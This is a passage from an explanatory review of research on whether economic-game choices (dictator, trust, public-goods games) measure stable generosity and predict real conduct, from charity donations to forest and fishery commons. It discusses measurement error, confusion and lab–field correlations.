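In the first three rows, the model's predicted totals are about right, but its predictions of who would cooperate are mostly wrong. Of the 20 students predicted to contribute nothing, 13 contributed something. The guilt parameter helped to identify who would cooperate only among second movers, and the model greatly overestimated the total for that group.

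The success with averages is also less impressive than it sounds. Blanco and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if they could not reject that the predicted and actual totals were equal, a lenient test with 61 people. A prediction of 30 cooperators passed although only 21 cooperated. The model also doesn't determine the first two totals exactly, because it allows people with low guilt to offer half and people with high guilt to contribute nothing, depending on what they expect of others.

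### Which choices go together

The students' choices were not random, however. Blanco and colleagues report correlations between all six decisions:

| | Dictator (guilt) | Ultimatum offer | Public good | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable ultimatum offer | −0.03 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Dictator (guilt) | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Ultimatum offer | | | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
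| Public-goods contribution | | | | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| First mover | | | | | 0.43 |

The average of the 15 correlations is about 0.21. Each decision is a single choice or a single switching point, so noise must lower the correlations somewhat. If every decision had a reliability of 0.5, the average true correlation would be about 0.42. Blanco and colleagues did not have the students play the games again, so nobody knows the actual reliabilities.

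Repaying cooperation as second mover was related to nearly everything else measured. A third of the students also followed one of two consistent patterns. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half of their money, while eleven did none of these things. If the four choices had been unrelated, only about eight students would have fitted either pattern.

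The inequality model cannot explain why people who cooperate as second movers also tend to cooperate as first movers, because being willing to repay cooperation is no help to someone moving first. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people expect others to be like themselves, so a student who would repay cooperation expects others to repay it and risks cooperating first. The same explanation fits the correlation of 0.40 between the offers people make and the lowest offers they will accept, since someone who would reject £5 would expect others to reject it too, and so would offer more.

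Apart from that link, rejecting low offers is largely unrelated to the other choices. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues also reported in 2012 that people who rejected unfair ultimatum offers were no more generous in dictator games, no more cooperative in prisoner's dilemmas and no more likely to repay trust. They interpreted rejection as a refusal to accept an inferior position. Whatever the motive, ultimatum rejections are a poor way to identify people who will be kind or cooperative.

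### Evidence for stable traits

Larger studies have found more consistency than Blanco's. Yamagishi and colleagues argued in 2013 that cooperative behavior is not specific to each game, and that it depends on people's expectations of others as well as their preferences. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people online. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and the correlations were about as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. They called this tendency a "cooperative phenotype". It was unrelated to punishing people who break norms, which fits the other studies' finding that ultimatum rejections are separate from cooperation.

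Correlations that persist over four months are hard to attribute to a passing mood, but they could still come partly from a lasting habit of answering online surveys in a certain way. With more than a thousand participants, even a small correlation can be statistically clear.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, measured each person far more thoroughly. Students in Zurich came to the laboratory in February 2010 and again in May, and each time made 117 choices between two divisions of money. The choices differed in how much it cost to raise or lower the other player's income, whether the chooser was ahead or behind, and whether the other player had just treated her kindly or unkindly. The analysis covers 160 students who attended both sessions.

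Instead of deciding in advance which kinds of people exist, the researchers used a statistical model that sorts participants into groups with similar preferences. Three groups described the data best:

| Type | Share of students | Would pay when ahead | Would pay when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 35–40% | 86 cents to give the other $1 | 19 cents to give the other $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents to give the other $1 | 7 cents to give the other $1 |
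| Behindness averse | about 10% | no significant amount | 78 cents to take $1 from the other |

The model assigned 121 of the 160 students (76 percent) to the same type in both sessions. If students had changed types at random while the shares stayed at about 50, 40 and 10 percent, roughly 42 percent would have landed in the same type twice. The assignments were therefore much more stable than chance, though about a quarter of the students changed type. The two altruistic types were more stable than the small third one. The preference for rewarding kindness was the least stable preference, and it weakened between February and May.

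The main reason for the contrast with Blanco's results is probably the number of choices. If a single choice has a reliability *R*, the average of *k* similar choices has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}.$$

One choice with a reliability of 0.25 is mostly noise, but the average of 39 such choices would have a reliability of 0.93. This calculation assumes that errors are independent from one choice to the next, which is optimistic when someone makes many similar choices in a row. Field studies that average several choices also gain reliability.

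Averaging does not fully explain why the two studies' results differ, though. Bruhin and colleagues repeated the same task, whereas Blanco and colleagues moved people between strategically different tasks. To test prediction across tasks, Bruhin and colleagues also had their Zurich students play ten trust games as second movers and two games in which they could reward or punish another player. A student's type predicted these choices substantially better than demographic information and personality scores alone, and almost as well as separate estimates for each student. The three types together use only 12 preference parameters, compared with 640 for the separate estimates.

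The model predicted that the behindness-averse students would never repay trust, because they put no positive value on the other player's income, yet they did repay it when doing so was not too expensive. The model would also fit the ordinary dictator game poorly. Giving away $1 in that game costs $1, and even the strongly altruistic type would on average pay only 86 cents to give someone $1. Apart from random error and differences within a type, the model therefore predicts that nearly everyone would keep the whole sum, which is not what dictators do. Bruhin and colleagues acknowledge that their model may apply poorly where people can choose any amount along a range.

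The prices also help explain why other studies classify so many people as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type, while James Andreoni and John Miller classified 47 percent of their participants as selfish in 2002. Someone who would spend at most 15 cents to give another person a dollar looks selfish in any game where giving a dollar costs more than that, but might still help a stranger in small ways, such as by giving directions.

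### Using one measurement to correct another

Researchers who cannot ask for 117 choices can ask for two and use the second as an *instrument* for the first, meaning a variable that is related to the trait but not to the first measurement's error. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed ways of doing this and applied them to the repeated surveys of Caltech students.

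Suppose true generosity has a variance of 100, each of two game choices measures it with independent noise that also has a variance of 100, and every extra point of generosity raises donations by 40 cents. The covariance between the first choice and donations is then 40. An ordinary regression divides this by the first choice's total variance of 200, which gives an estimate of 20 cents. The instrumental method divides the covariance between the second choice and donations, also 40, by the covariance between the two choices. Because the errors in the two choices are unrelated, the covariance between the choices is 100, and the estimate is the correct 40 cents. Gillen and colleagues use each measurement as an instrument for the other, which avoids discarding half the information.

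When researchers have measured both traits twice, they can correct a correlation in the same way:

$$\hat r_{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(X_1, Y_1)}{\sqrt{\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2)\,\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2)}}.$$

Correcting for measurement error raises both the estimated correlation and its uncertainty. With 61 people, an observed correlation of 0.21 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.44. If both measures were known to have a reliability of 0.5, the corrected interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.88, and estimating the reliabilities would widen it further. Blanco's data are therefore consistent with either no general trait or a strong one.

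Gillen and colleagues replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for measurement error. For example, different measures of attitudes to risk were much more closely related than they had seemed. Noise can also create false findings. Men choose competitive pay more often than women, and researchers had concluded that attitudes to risk and overconfidence explained only part of the gap. When both were measured better, the gap could no longer be distinguished from their effects. None of the three experiments tested generosity or cooperation, so the results show that noise matters in experiments like these, but not how much of it there is in a dictator game.

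The method also fails if the second measurement repeats the first one's error. Li (2025), in *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models*, notes that bias remains when the error is correlated with the instrument, the true variable or the other variables in the regression, and proposes bounds on the answer for such cases. For example, if a student misreads the rules of a public-goods game in the same way in February and in May, both measurements will contain the error caused by her misunderstanding.

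### Kindness or confusion

Mistakes are a serious concern in public-goods games because they can look like cooperation. A selfish player who understands the rules contributes nothing, so mistakes can only raise her contribution.

In 1995 Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion by changing how he paid players. In one version of the game, players earned money according to how their result ranked within the group. Contributing helped the others overtake the contributor, and the group could gain nothing from cooperation, so Andreoni treated contributions in this version as confusion. A second version used the ordinary payoffs but also told players their rank, and he attributed the additional contributions there to kindness. On average, about half of all cooperation came from people who understood that they would earn more by free riding but still cooperated.

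Later experimenters replaced the other players with computers. Contributing to a computer's earnings benefits nobody, so a participant who knows she is playing against computers has no reason to be kind. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban used this design in 2002 and also attributed about half of cooperation to confusion.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West drew a more radical conclusion in 2013, when they rejected social preferences as the explanation for cooperation in these games. They did so because participants contributed similar amounts in ordinary games and in a version where they put money into a "black box" without knowing that other people were involved. In 2016, with Claire El Mouden, they had people play with computers and state how much they would contribute for each amount the computers contributed. Many participants matched the computers' contributions, as conditional cooperators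 match those of people. These participants were also more likely to misunderstand the game, often believing that the most profitable contribution depended on what the others gave.

This is a strong objection to reading a conditional cooperator's choices as a taste for fairness. It is weaker evidence that she has no such taste, because she may bring a habit of matching others from daily life and apply it to a computer without thinking. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's results are also hard to explain by confusion alone. Groups of people who waited at imaginary red lights kept up their contributions, while contributions in the other groups fell. For confusion to explain this difference, it would have to last longer among the people who waited.

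Guangrong Wang and colleagues replied directly in 2024, in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They gave participants more training and checked whether each knew which choice would earn the most. Participants then contributed significantly more with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioral types also differed. The researchers concluded that social preferences play a crucial part in contributions to human groups. Participants still gave something to computers, which the researchers attributed mainly to social norms. The training may have affected the comparison, since teaching people how to maximize earnings can suggest that they should do so when no other person is involved.

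The two sides' results are compatible if the amount of confusion depends on how well the experimenter explains the game. Blanco and colleagues tried counting contributions of less than half as non-contributions, in case the small ones were mistakes, but the model did no better at identifying individuals. Confusion was less of a concern for Bruhin and colleagues, because their participants chose between two stated divisions of money and all of them eventually answered the control questions correctly.

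Stable confusion limits how well contributions predict behavior elsewhere, just as noise does, but it is harder to detect. Suppose half of the variation in contributions reflects cooperativeness and half reflects a lasting misunderstanding of the game that doesn't affect behavior outside it. Contributions would correlate perfectly across two plays, but at most 0.71 with cooperative behavior outside the game, and using the second play as an instrument would not correct this. A researcher could reduce the problem by having the same people also play with computers and subtracting those contributions.

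## Do a person's game choices predict conduct outside the laboratory?

To find out whether a game identifies generous or cooperative people, researchers have to observe the same people in the game and outside it. They usually report a *lab–field correlation*, the correlation across people between a choice in the game and conduct elsewhere. This correlation is lower when the measurements are noisy, when participants misunderstand the game, or when they follow different norms in the two settings.

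### Seven games and five requests

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez ran the broadest single test at the London School of Economics in the summer of 2012. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students of the University of London, for three sessions in one week. They described the experiment in detail in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015) and published it with a meta-analysis of earlier work in *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019).

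In the first session, participants reported on a 20-item scale how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a four-player public-goods game, each once, and were paid for one game chosen at random. In the third, they did an unrelated task about consumer products. They then collected £30 in notes and coins and left one at a time, about three minutes apart. Outside, a research assistant made one of five requests.

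| Request | People asked | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

People played the games much as they do elsewhere. In the dictator game, 37 percent gave nothing and 25 percent gave half. Their choices were fairly consistent from game to game. Dictator gifts correlated at 0.48 with ultimatum offers and at 0.50 with the amount people returned in the trust game after receiving a transfer of £5.

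The same choices showed almost no relation to what people did outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations, pairing eight game decisions with each of the five requests and with the three donation requests combined. The only significant correlation was between the amount people sent as first movers in the trust game and the amount they gave to the children's charity (0.54). Dictator gifts, which should have predicted charity better, had correlations of −0.25 with donations to the children's charity and 0.20 with donations to the environmental one.

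In 11 of the 18 regressions where the researchers combined several game choices, the choices explained less than 7 percent of the variation in the outcome. The highest figure was 32 percent, but such figures mean little in samples this small. In a sample of 50 people, four choices unrelated to the outcome would still explain about 8 percent of its variation on average.

Game choices were slightly more closely related to self-reported past behavior. Dictator gifts and returns in the second trust game each correlated at 0.20 with the total score, which covered 20 kinds of behavior, and public-goods contributions correlated at 0.14, but no regression explained more than 6 percent of the variation. Such a score should be less noisy than one response to one request. But people who like to present themselves as generous may do so both on a questionnaire and in a game.

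### What 50 people can and cannot show

If the true correlation between a game and a request is 0.14, a study of 50 people will find a significant result only about one time in six, and a study needs about 400 people to find one four times out of five. Half of the London game decisions were even harder to test because only half of the participants made them. The many non-significant correlations are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be.

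The result is still some evidence. Only one of the 48 correlations was significant. Two or three would be significant by chance if every true correlation were zero, and about eight would be if every one were 0.14. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the same people contributed to many of the correlations.

The combined donation requests are more informative, since they covered up to 180 people. The correlation between dictator gifts and these donations was −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.09. The interval just excludes 0.14, although combining three appeals of unequal popularity adds some noise. The experiment provides little evidence either way about helping, because only six people refused to carry the boxes, too few to test whether game choices predict refusal.

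Each person also faced only one request, and noise in a single response lowers the correlation. A generous person may refuse, for example, because they are late for a train. The setting probably raised the correlation, if it had any effect. Participants met the research assistant just outside the laboratory with their pay in their pockets, and anyone who suspected that the request was part of the study would have had a reason to behave as they had in the games.

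### Earlier studies of the same people in both settings

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's working paper lists 27 earlier studies of the relation between game choices and conduct outside the laboratory. Eight found a relation, five found none, and fourteen had mixed results. Some of the eight concern people who manage or use a shared resource, and are partly about communities rather than individuals. The rest of the eight mostly compare one game with one kind of conduct.

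Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier (2008) had Zurich students divide money between themselves and a fund or charity, then compared their gifts with their donations to the university's two student funds. In the working paper, which lists 99 and 83 students in the two versions, they report a weak relation that appeared only in the charity version. Falk and colleagues put the correlation with donations at 0.29 among Zurich students who played a game of this kind. According to Levitt and List's account of Benz and Meier's study, students who had never given to the funds still gave away about 60 percent of their money in the laboratory. Using zero giving in the game to identify non-donors would therefore have missed most of them.

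Dean Karlan's 2005 study tested whether game choices predicted loan repayment among 864 women in a village banking programme in Ayacucho, Peru. Women who returned more as second movers in a trust game repaid more reliably, but those who sent more as first movers repaid less reliably. Public-goods contributions did not predict repayment. Karlan argues that sending money to a stranger is partly a gamble, so people who send more tend to be those who take risks. Averaging the two trust-game moves into one measure of "social capital" would have lost much of the second move's power to predict repayment.

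Nicole Baran, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2010) found a clearer link between game choices and conduct outside the laboratory. Among 462 MBA students in Chicago, those who repaid trust more generously in the game also gave more to their university. Repaying a first mover and giving to one's business school are both motivated by reciprocity.

Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner (2013) tested whether students in Cologne and Bern who gave more in a dictator game were also more likely to return a letter meant for someone else. In samples of 27 and 75, the relation was weak. Returning someone's mail is closer to honesty than to generosity, so a stronger relation would have been surprising. Jeffrey Carpenter and Caitlin Myers (2010) studied volunteer firefighters in Vermont and their neighbors. Dictator choices were related to being a volunteer and to the training hours firefighters reported,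 but not to the recorded number of calls they answered. This difference is a reason for caution about studies that rely on people's accounts of their own conduct.

### An average of 0.14, and what publication does to it

*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the correlations between lab and field behavior in the 2019 meta-analysis averaged 0.14, and that only 39.7 percent of them were statistically significant. A correlation of 0.14 corresponds to about 2 percent of the variation in conduct.

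The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to write up positive results and journals are more likely to accept them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez think this bias is worse than usual here, because a game's failure to predict some behavior seems uninteresting if nobody had a strong reason to expect otherwise, while it is easy to find an analogy that explains a success. One of the successes is a study by Florian Englmaier and Georg Gebhardt (2010), which related public-goods contributions to how fast 20 students registered library books in a group task. In a sample of 20, only correlations above about 0.44 are significant, so a significant estimate will be far too large unless the true relation is strong.

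Selective publication could produce figures close to the actual ones even if the true correlation were much smaller. Suppose the true correlation is 0.05, every study has 100 participants, and journals publish all significant positive results but only one in ten of the others. The published correlations would average about 0.13, and 44 percent would be significant. Selection is unlikely to be that severe, since most of the 27 studies reported at least some failures. But the average and the share of significant results do not rule it out, and 0.14 is best read as a somewhat high estimate for a typical game and a typical outcome.

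### Turning a dictator game into a donation

Low average predictive power might mean that games cannot predict conduct, or only that researchers use games too unlike the conduct they want to predict. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested the second possibility with 440 people at a university in Barcelona. They changed the dictator game one step at a time until it resembled a street collection.

In the standard version, dictators divided €5 with another participant. In the second, the recipient was a medical charity. In the third, participants first earned the money by typing strings of characters. In the last, they received their earnings in coins, and a woman with a collection bucket at the laboratory door asked them to give to the same charity. They knew throughout that they were in a study.

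A few days later, the participants came back for unrelated tasks and received €15 in cash. As they crossed a campus square, another woman asked them to donate to a similar charity. A few weeks later, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded how far each person followed the links.

| Version of the game | Average gift | Correlation with donations | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
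|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dictator game | €1.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Charity as recipient | €2.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Charity, earned money | €1.34 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Charity, earned money, face to face | €1.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Naming a charity as the recipient made gifts larger but did not improve the game's prediction of donations on the square, because it also drew gifts from people who would give nothing there. Those people gave the charity an average of €1.96 in the game, just as Benz and Meier's non-donors in Zurich had been generous. Having participants earn the money improved the prediction most, apparently because people who would not donate their own money stopped giving in the game too. Having them meet the collector in person improved it only slightly more, and that improvement could easily be due to chance.

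The final version explained 43 percent of the variation in donations, compared with 4 percent for the standard game. This is an impressive result, but the two requests were nearly the same. Both times a woman with a bucket asked for money for a well-known charity, only days apart, and some participants may have wanted to be consistent. Control groups who had not played the games gave similar amounts on the square, so playing did not change the average. But a wish for consistency could still have affected individuals without changing the average, if it led both givers and refusers to repeat their earlier choices.

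None of the changes improved the prediction of interest in volunteering. Among 366 people, donations and interest in volunteering had a correlation of only 0.02. If one strong trait of generosity drove both, they should have been clearly correlated. The low figure is partly due to noise, since more than 60 percent of people never clicked on the first link, perhaps because they seldom open university emails. Still, it suggests that weak prediction is not peculiar to games, because one kind act outside the laboratory can predict another just as poorly as the standard game does.

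Standard psychological questionnaires predicted donations only about as well as the ordinary dictator game did. Wang and Navarro-Martinez also measured five broad personality traits and four aspects of empathy. None had a correlation with donations above 0.13 in either direction, and all nine together explained 7 percent of the variation.

### Averaging many choices and many days

The other way to raise the correlation is to keep the abstract games and collect more data. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their helpful acts for 14 days with a *day reconstruction method*, in which people go back over the events of their day. The games correlated weakly with single acts. Prediction improved substantially as the researchers averaged over more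 game rounds and more acts, and improved further when they corrected statistically for measurement error.

A hypothetical example shows why averaging can matter so much. Suppose cooperativeness in the games and helpfulness in daily life have a true correlation of 0.5, one play of a game has a reliability of 0.4, and one day's behavior has a reliability of 0.2.

| What the researcher compares | Observed correlation |
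|---|---|
| One play with one day | 0.14 |
| Seven plays with one day | 0.20 |
| One play with 14 days | 0.28 |
| Seven plays with 14 days | 0.40 |

In this example, a researcher gains more from improving the measure of daily life than from improving the measure of play. Many of the earlier studies controlled the game carefully but measured daily life by a single donation or returned letter.

Averaging predicts how helpful a person is over a fortnight, not whether she will give to a particular collector this afternoon. The Barcelona experiment suggests that a game would better predict a single decision like that if it copied the situation. People also reported their own good deeds, and averaging would not correct for any habit of exaggerating them.

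### Which conduct should each game predict?

Researchers could argue less about failed predictions if they agreed beforehand on what a game should predict. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) tried to establish what researchers expect games to predict. They read 52 articles from leading economics journals that used abstract games without field data, and found that 34 linked the games to some real setting. They then used the language model GPT-4o to classify 433 articles from six other journals. In an earlier trial on the leading journals, the model had selected only 33 of the 52 articles chosen by hand, but it ranked the settings similarly (a correlation of 0.81).

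Finally, 89 members of a mailing list for experimental economists named situations that they thought were closely related to each game.

| Game | Settings named most often | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Charity | 48% |
| Ultimatum | Negotiations | 23% |
| Trust | Finance and investment; social and household life | 19% each |
| Public goods | Social and household life; environmental policy | 14%; 13% |

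The list records what experts expect the games to predict, which is not evidence that they predict it. But because nearly half of the answers about the dictator game named charity, a researcher who finds no relation between the two cannot easily blame the choice of setting. The correlations between dictator gifts and charitable donations described above are −0.06 in London, 0.21 in Barcelona and 0.29 in Zurich. So even in the setting that experts consider the best match, the ordinary game predicts an individual's donation only weakly.

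Many of the categories are too broad to settle such arguments. "Political and social issues" appeared in 59 percent of the articles that GPT-4o linked to a real setting, and almost any conduct could fit that heading. A stricter list would specify the act, the people involved and the size of the correlation the researcher expects.

### How large a correlation is useful?

Ranking individuals requires a much higher correlation between game choices and outside conduct than comparing large groups does. The table below assumes that both measures follow a normal distribution. Its middle column gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who gave more in the game is also more generous outside it. Guessing would be right half the time. The last column gives the number of people needed in each group for the games to detect, four times out of five, a difference of half a standard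 deviation in the groups' average conduct. It assumes that differences between groups follow the same pattern as differences between individuals.

| Lab–field correlation | Ranks two people correctly | Players needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 54% | 3,200 |
| 0.21 | 57% | 1,420 |
| 0.40 | 63% | 390 |
| 0.65 | 73% | 150 |

With a correlation of 0.14, a single game choice is useless for judging an individual and impractical for comparing groups. Careful averaging might raise the correlation to around 0.4. A few hundred players per group would then be enough for a comparison, but an employer who used the game to choose between two applicants would be wrong more than a third of the time. A correlation of 0.65 is good enough for a rough ranking, but more than a quarter of pairs would still be in the wrong order, which is too many for a decision that matters to the person concerned, such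 as a loan.

Weak predictors are more useful to someone who can select many people cheaply and tolerate mistakes. Suppose a charity approached only the fifth of people who gave most in a game. Their donations would average about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean if the correlation between game giving and donations were 0.14, and about 0.9 above if it were 0.65. But the charity could probably do better by selecting people who donated last year.

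### Lost wallets and differences between countries

Countries, like villages, can be easier to rank than individuals. They can also differ for reasons, such as laws and customs, that do not vary between two neighbors. A correlation across countries may therefore be strong even if the same measures barely predict what an individual does.

Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd (2019) measured honesty in 40 countries with more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets. Research assistants handed them in at the front desks of banks, hotels, theaters, post offices and other places, saying they had found them on the street. Each wallet held business cards with the owner's email address, and some also held about $13 in local money. Employees contacted the owner about 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. National rates ranged from about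 14 percent in China to 76 percent in Switzerland. Nearly all of that range reflects real differences in how often employees wrote, because with an average of some 430 wallets per country, chance would move a typical national rate by only two or three percentage points.

The same four researchers later compared the wallet rates with survey measures of social capital. Across countries, reporting rates correlated strongly with the share of people who say that most people can be trusted. But when Edward Glaeser and colleagues (2000) had 196 Harvard students play a trust game and answer twelve questions about trusting attitudes, ten of the questions had no relation to how much the students sent. Questions about trust can thus be a good guide to which countries return wallets even if they poorly predict which students will trust a stranger with money.

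Nobody in the wallet study played an economic game, so it supports the validity of national surveys, not of the games. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) ran a closer test. They had students in 23 countries roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Students reported high numbers more often in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. The laboratory results therefore tracked conduct across societies, but the task measures honesty, and generosity or cooperation might not follow the same pattern.

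Comparisons between countries also depend on whether an act means the same thing in each. In 2023, Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the wallet experiment in China, counting emails and also checking what had happened to the wallets. Many employees who never wrote to the owner had kept the wallet safe for collection. The original measure, which counted only emails, would have classed them as failing to return it.

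## Public-goods games and the management of real commons

A game is most likely to predict behavior when the real situation has the same structure. For the public-goods game, that situation is a *commons*, such as a forest, fishery or pasture that many people use and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. A herder who keeps his cattle out of a shared forest has to find other grass himself, while everyone benefits from the trees that survive, so he has the same temptation to free ride as a player in the game.

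Commons are also a good test because the players can be the people who use the resource, and researchers can count trees or measure the mesh of fishing nets instead of relying on what people report about their own behavior. If the games don't predict behavior here, they seem unlikely to predict it elsewhere. The match is still imperfect because players usually give to a common account, while herders and fishers have to refrain from taking. Participants in List's dictator games behaved very differently once they could take.

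### Forest groups in Ethiopia

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups of forest users in the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia. Cattle had been eating the young trees, and the forest was shrinking by 3 percent a year. From 2000, the regional government and a German development agency gave existing groups property rights over blocks of forest. Foresters counted the young trees in 2005 and found between 13 and more than 165 per hectare. Groups with fewer trees pay a higher rent, but the whole group shares the cost, so a member who lets his cows into the forest still gains at the others' expense.

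Rustagi's *The Interdependence of Rules and Civic Values in Commons Management* describes the game and reanalyses the data with 51 groups. In 2008, 709 of the groups' 1,349 members played a public-goods game in pairs. Each player had six Birr, about a day's wage. The experimenter multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided the total equally between the two players, so contributing one Birr cost the player a quarter of a Birr.

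Each player also filled in a *contribution schedule*, stating how much he would give for each whole number of Birr his partner might give, from zero to six. A roll of a die decided which player's schedule counted. The schedule separates willingness to cooperate from beliefs about others, because the player doesn't have to guess what his partner will give. A free rider enters zero in all seven cases, while a conditional cooperator gives more when his partner gives more.

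Rustagi measured this tendency with the rank correlation between the partner's contributions and the player's responses. He classified a player as a conditional cooperator if the correlation was statistically significant, which requires a value of about 0.75 or more with seven pairs of numbers. The correlation reflects how responsive a player is, but hardly how generous he is. A player who matches his partner exactly scores 1, and one who responds with 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 scores 0.94 despite giving only a third as much.

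In their 2010 study, Rustagi and his co-authors found that groups differed in their share of conditional cooperators and that those with a larger share had more successful forests. Much of the benefit seemed to come from patrols. Patrolling takes hours of a member's time while the whole group benefits, so it is itself a public good, and they identified it as a key way conditional cooperators enforce cooperation. The patrol hours came from a survey, so they warrant the same caution as the training hours that Vermont's firefighters reported.

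### Cooperation needed grazing rules

The reanalysis changes the interpretation of that result. In 46 percent of the groups, written bylaws forbid grazing in the forest for two to five months of the rainy season, when tree seeds germinate. A first violation brings a warning, the second and third bring a fine per animal, and a fourth can lead to expulsion. Rustagi divided the groups by whether they had such bylaws and whether conditional cooperators were a majority.

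| Young trees per hectare | No grazing bylaws | Grazing bylaws |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators in the minority | 48 | 63 |
| Conditional cooperators in the majority | 48 | 98 |

(The figures other than the first add up the separate effects that Rustagi reports.)

Without bylaws, having a majority of conditional cooperators made no difference. The gap between 48 and 63 trees could easily be due to chance, so the data do not show whether bylaws help alone. Groups with both bylaws and a majority of conditional cooperators had far more trees than either factor alone would predict. In regressions, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combined measure went with 21 more young trees per hectare before adjustment. The estimate rose to 29 after Rustagi controlled for the earlier state of the forest, elevation, market distance, inequality in cattle ownership, group size, clan, village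 and other characteristics. Conditional cooperation, bylaws and the combined measure together explained half of the variation in tree counts.

Rustagi concludes that earlier work, including his own, may have credited conditional cooperation with effects that come from combining it with rules. His explanation resembles what happens in repeated public-goods games, where conditional cooperators start out hopeful, meet free riders and stop contributing. Bylaws give them rules to enforce, and conditional cooperators in groups with bylaws spent about twice as much time on patrol as those in groups without them. *Cooperation and the management of local common resources in remote rural communities*, a study of villages in Odisha, India, also found many conditional cooperators, but their expectations of one another were somewhat malleable, which offers some support for the idea that hope can change.

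A forester using the game to predict which groups would succeed would therefore also have to ask about their bylaws. The evidence for this combination is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because only about 23 groups had bylaws, and 51 observations is a small sample for regressions that adjust for clan and village.

Cattle eat young broadleaf trees but avoid conifers, which gave Rustagi another test. If bylaws and the people who enforce them keep cattle out, only the broadleaf trees should benefit. In the 38 groups with data on separate species, the combination of cooperation and bylaws was associated with more young broadleaf trees but had no detectable relation to young conifers. The relation was especially strong for *Hagenia abyssinica*, whose leaves cattle like. Differences in rainfall or soil could produce this pattern only if they favored the same trees that cattle prefer.

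### Traps, nets and catches

Exploitation of a fishery can be measured for each fisher, because each chooses his own equipment. Shrimp traps with small holes and nets with fine mesh catch young animals before they can grow and reproduce, so the fisher catches more today but leaves less for everyone later, including himself. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, used trap holes and net mesh to measure exploitation by Brazilian fishermen who depend on open-access waters for most or all of their income. Fishermen who cooperated more in a public-goods game exploited the fishery less, as did those who were more patient in a separate task.

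A fisher's trap is a better outcome measure than most in the previous section. It reflects a decision he lives with every working day, so it should be much less noisy than his response to one charity collector. Patience also matters separately from cooperation. A fisher with fine nets may care about his neighbors but need the money now, and a researcher who measured only cooperation would mistake his impatience for selfishness.

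Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017) found that fishermen who contributed more in a public-goods game also said they were more likely to denounce free riders. This fits the Ethiopian evidence on enforcement, but self-reports are weaker evidence than measurements of nets.

Jeffrey Carpenter and Erika Seki compared how shrimp fishermen in Toyama Bay, Japan, played a public-goods game with how productive they were at work. They reported in 2011 that the fishermen's social preferences were strongly linked to productivity, and that students' choices were a poor guide to the fishermen's. The shared good here is the crew's work, and a crew that works well together may deplete the shrimp faster. The result is good evidence that the game can predict teamwork, but not that cooperative fishermen conserve shrimp.

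### Where prediction failed

In 2012, Maarten Voors and colleagues found no meaningful relation between subsistence farmers' contributions in a standard public-goods game in Sierra Leone and the same farmers' behavior in a real development project in their communities. This failure is harder to dismiss than a dictator game's failure to predict who carries a box, because the players came from the relevant population and both situations involved a public good.

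Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking (2008) studied the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. People's choices in the games had little consistent relation to how much they shared or helped with collective work in their villages. But the games involved dividing money and punishing unfair divisions, so they did not closely resemble the collective work.

Susan Laury and Laura Taylor (2008) had American students play public-goods games and then let them donate to an organization that plants trees in their city. Students who mostly free rode in the games were less likely to donate. A finer estimate of each student's altruism, calculated from the same games, did not reliably predict donations. Trees in a city are a public good, but donating to plant them is also charity, and a student who never contributes to a group of strangers may prefer other charities.

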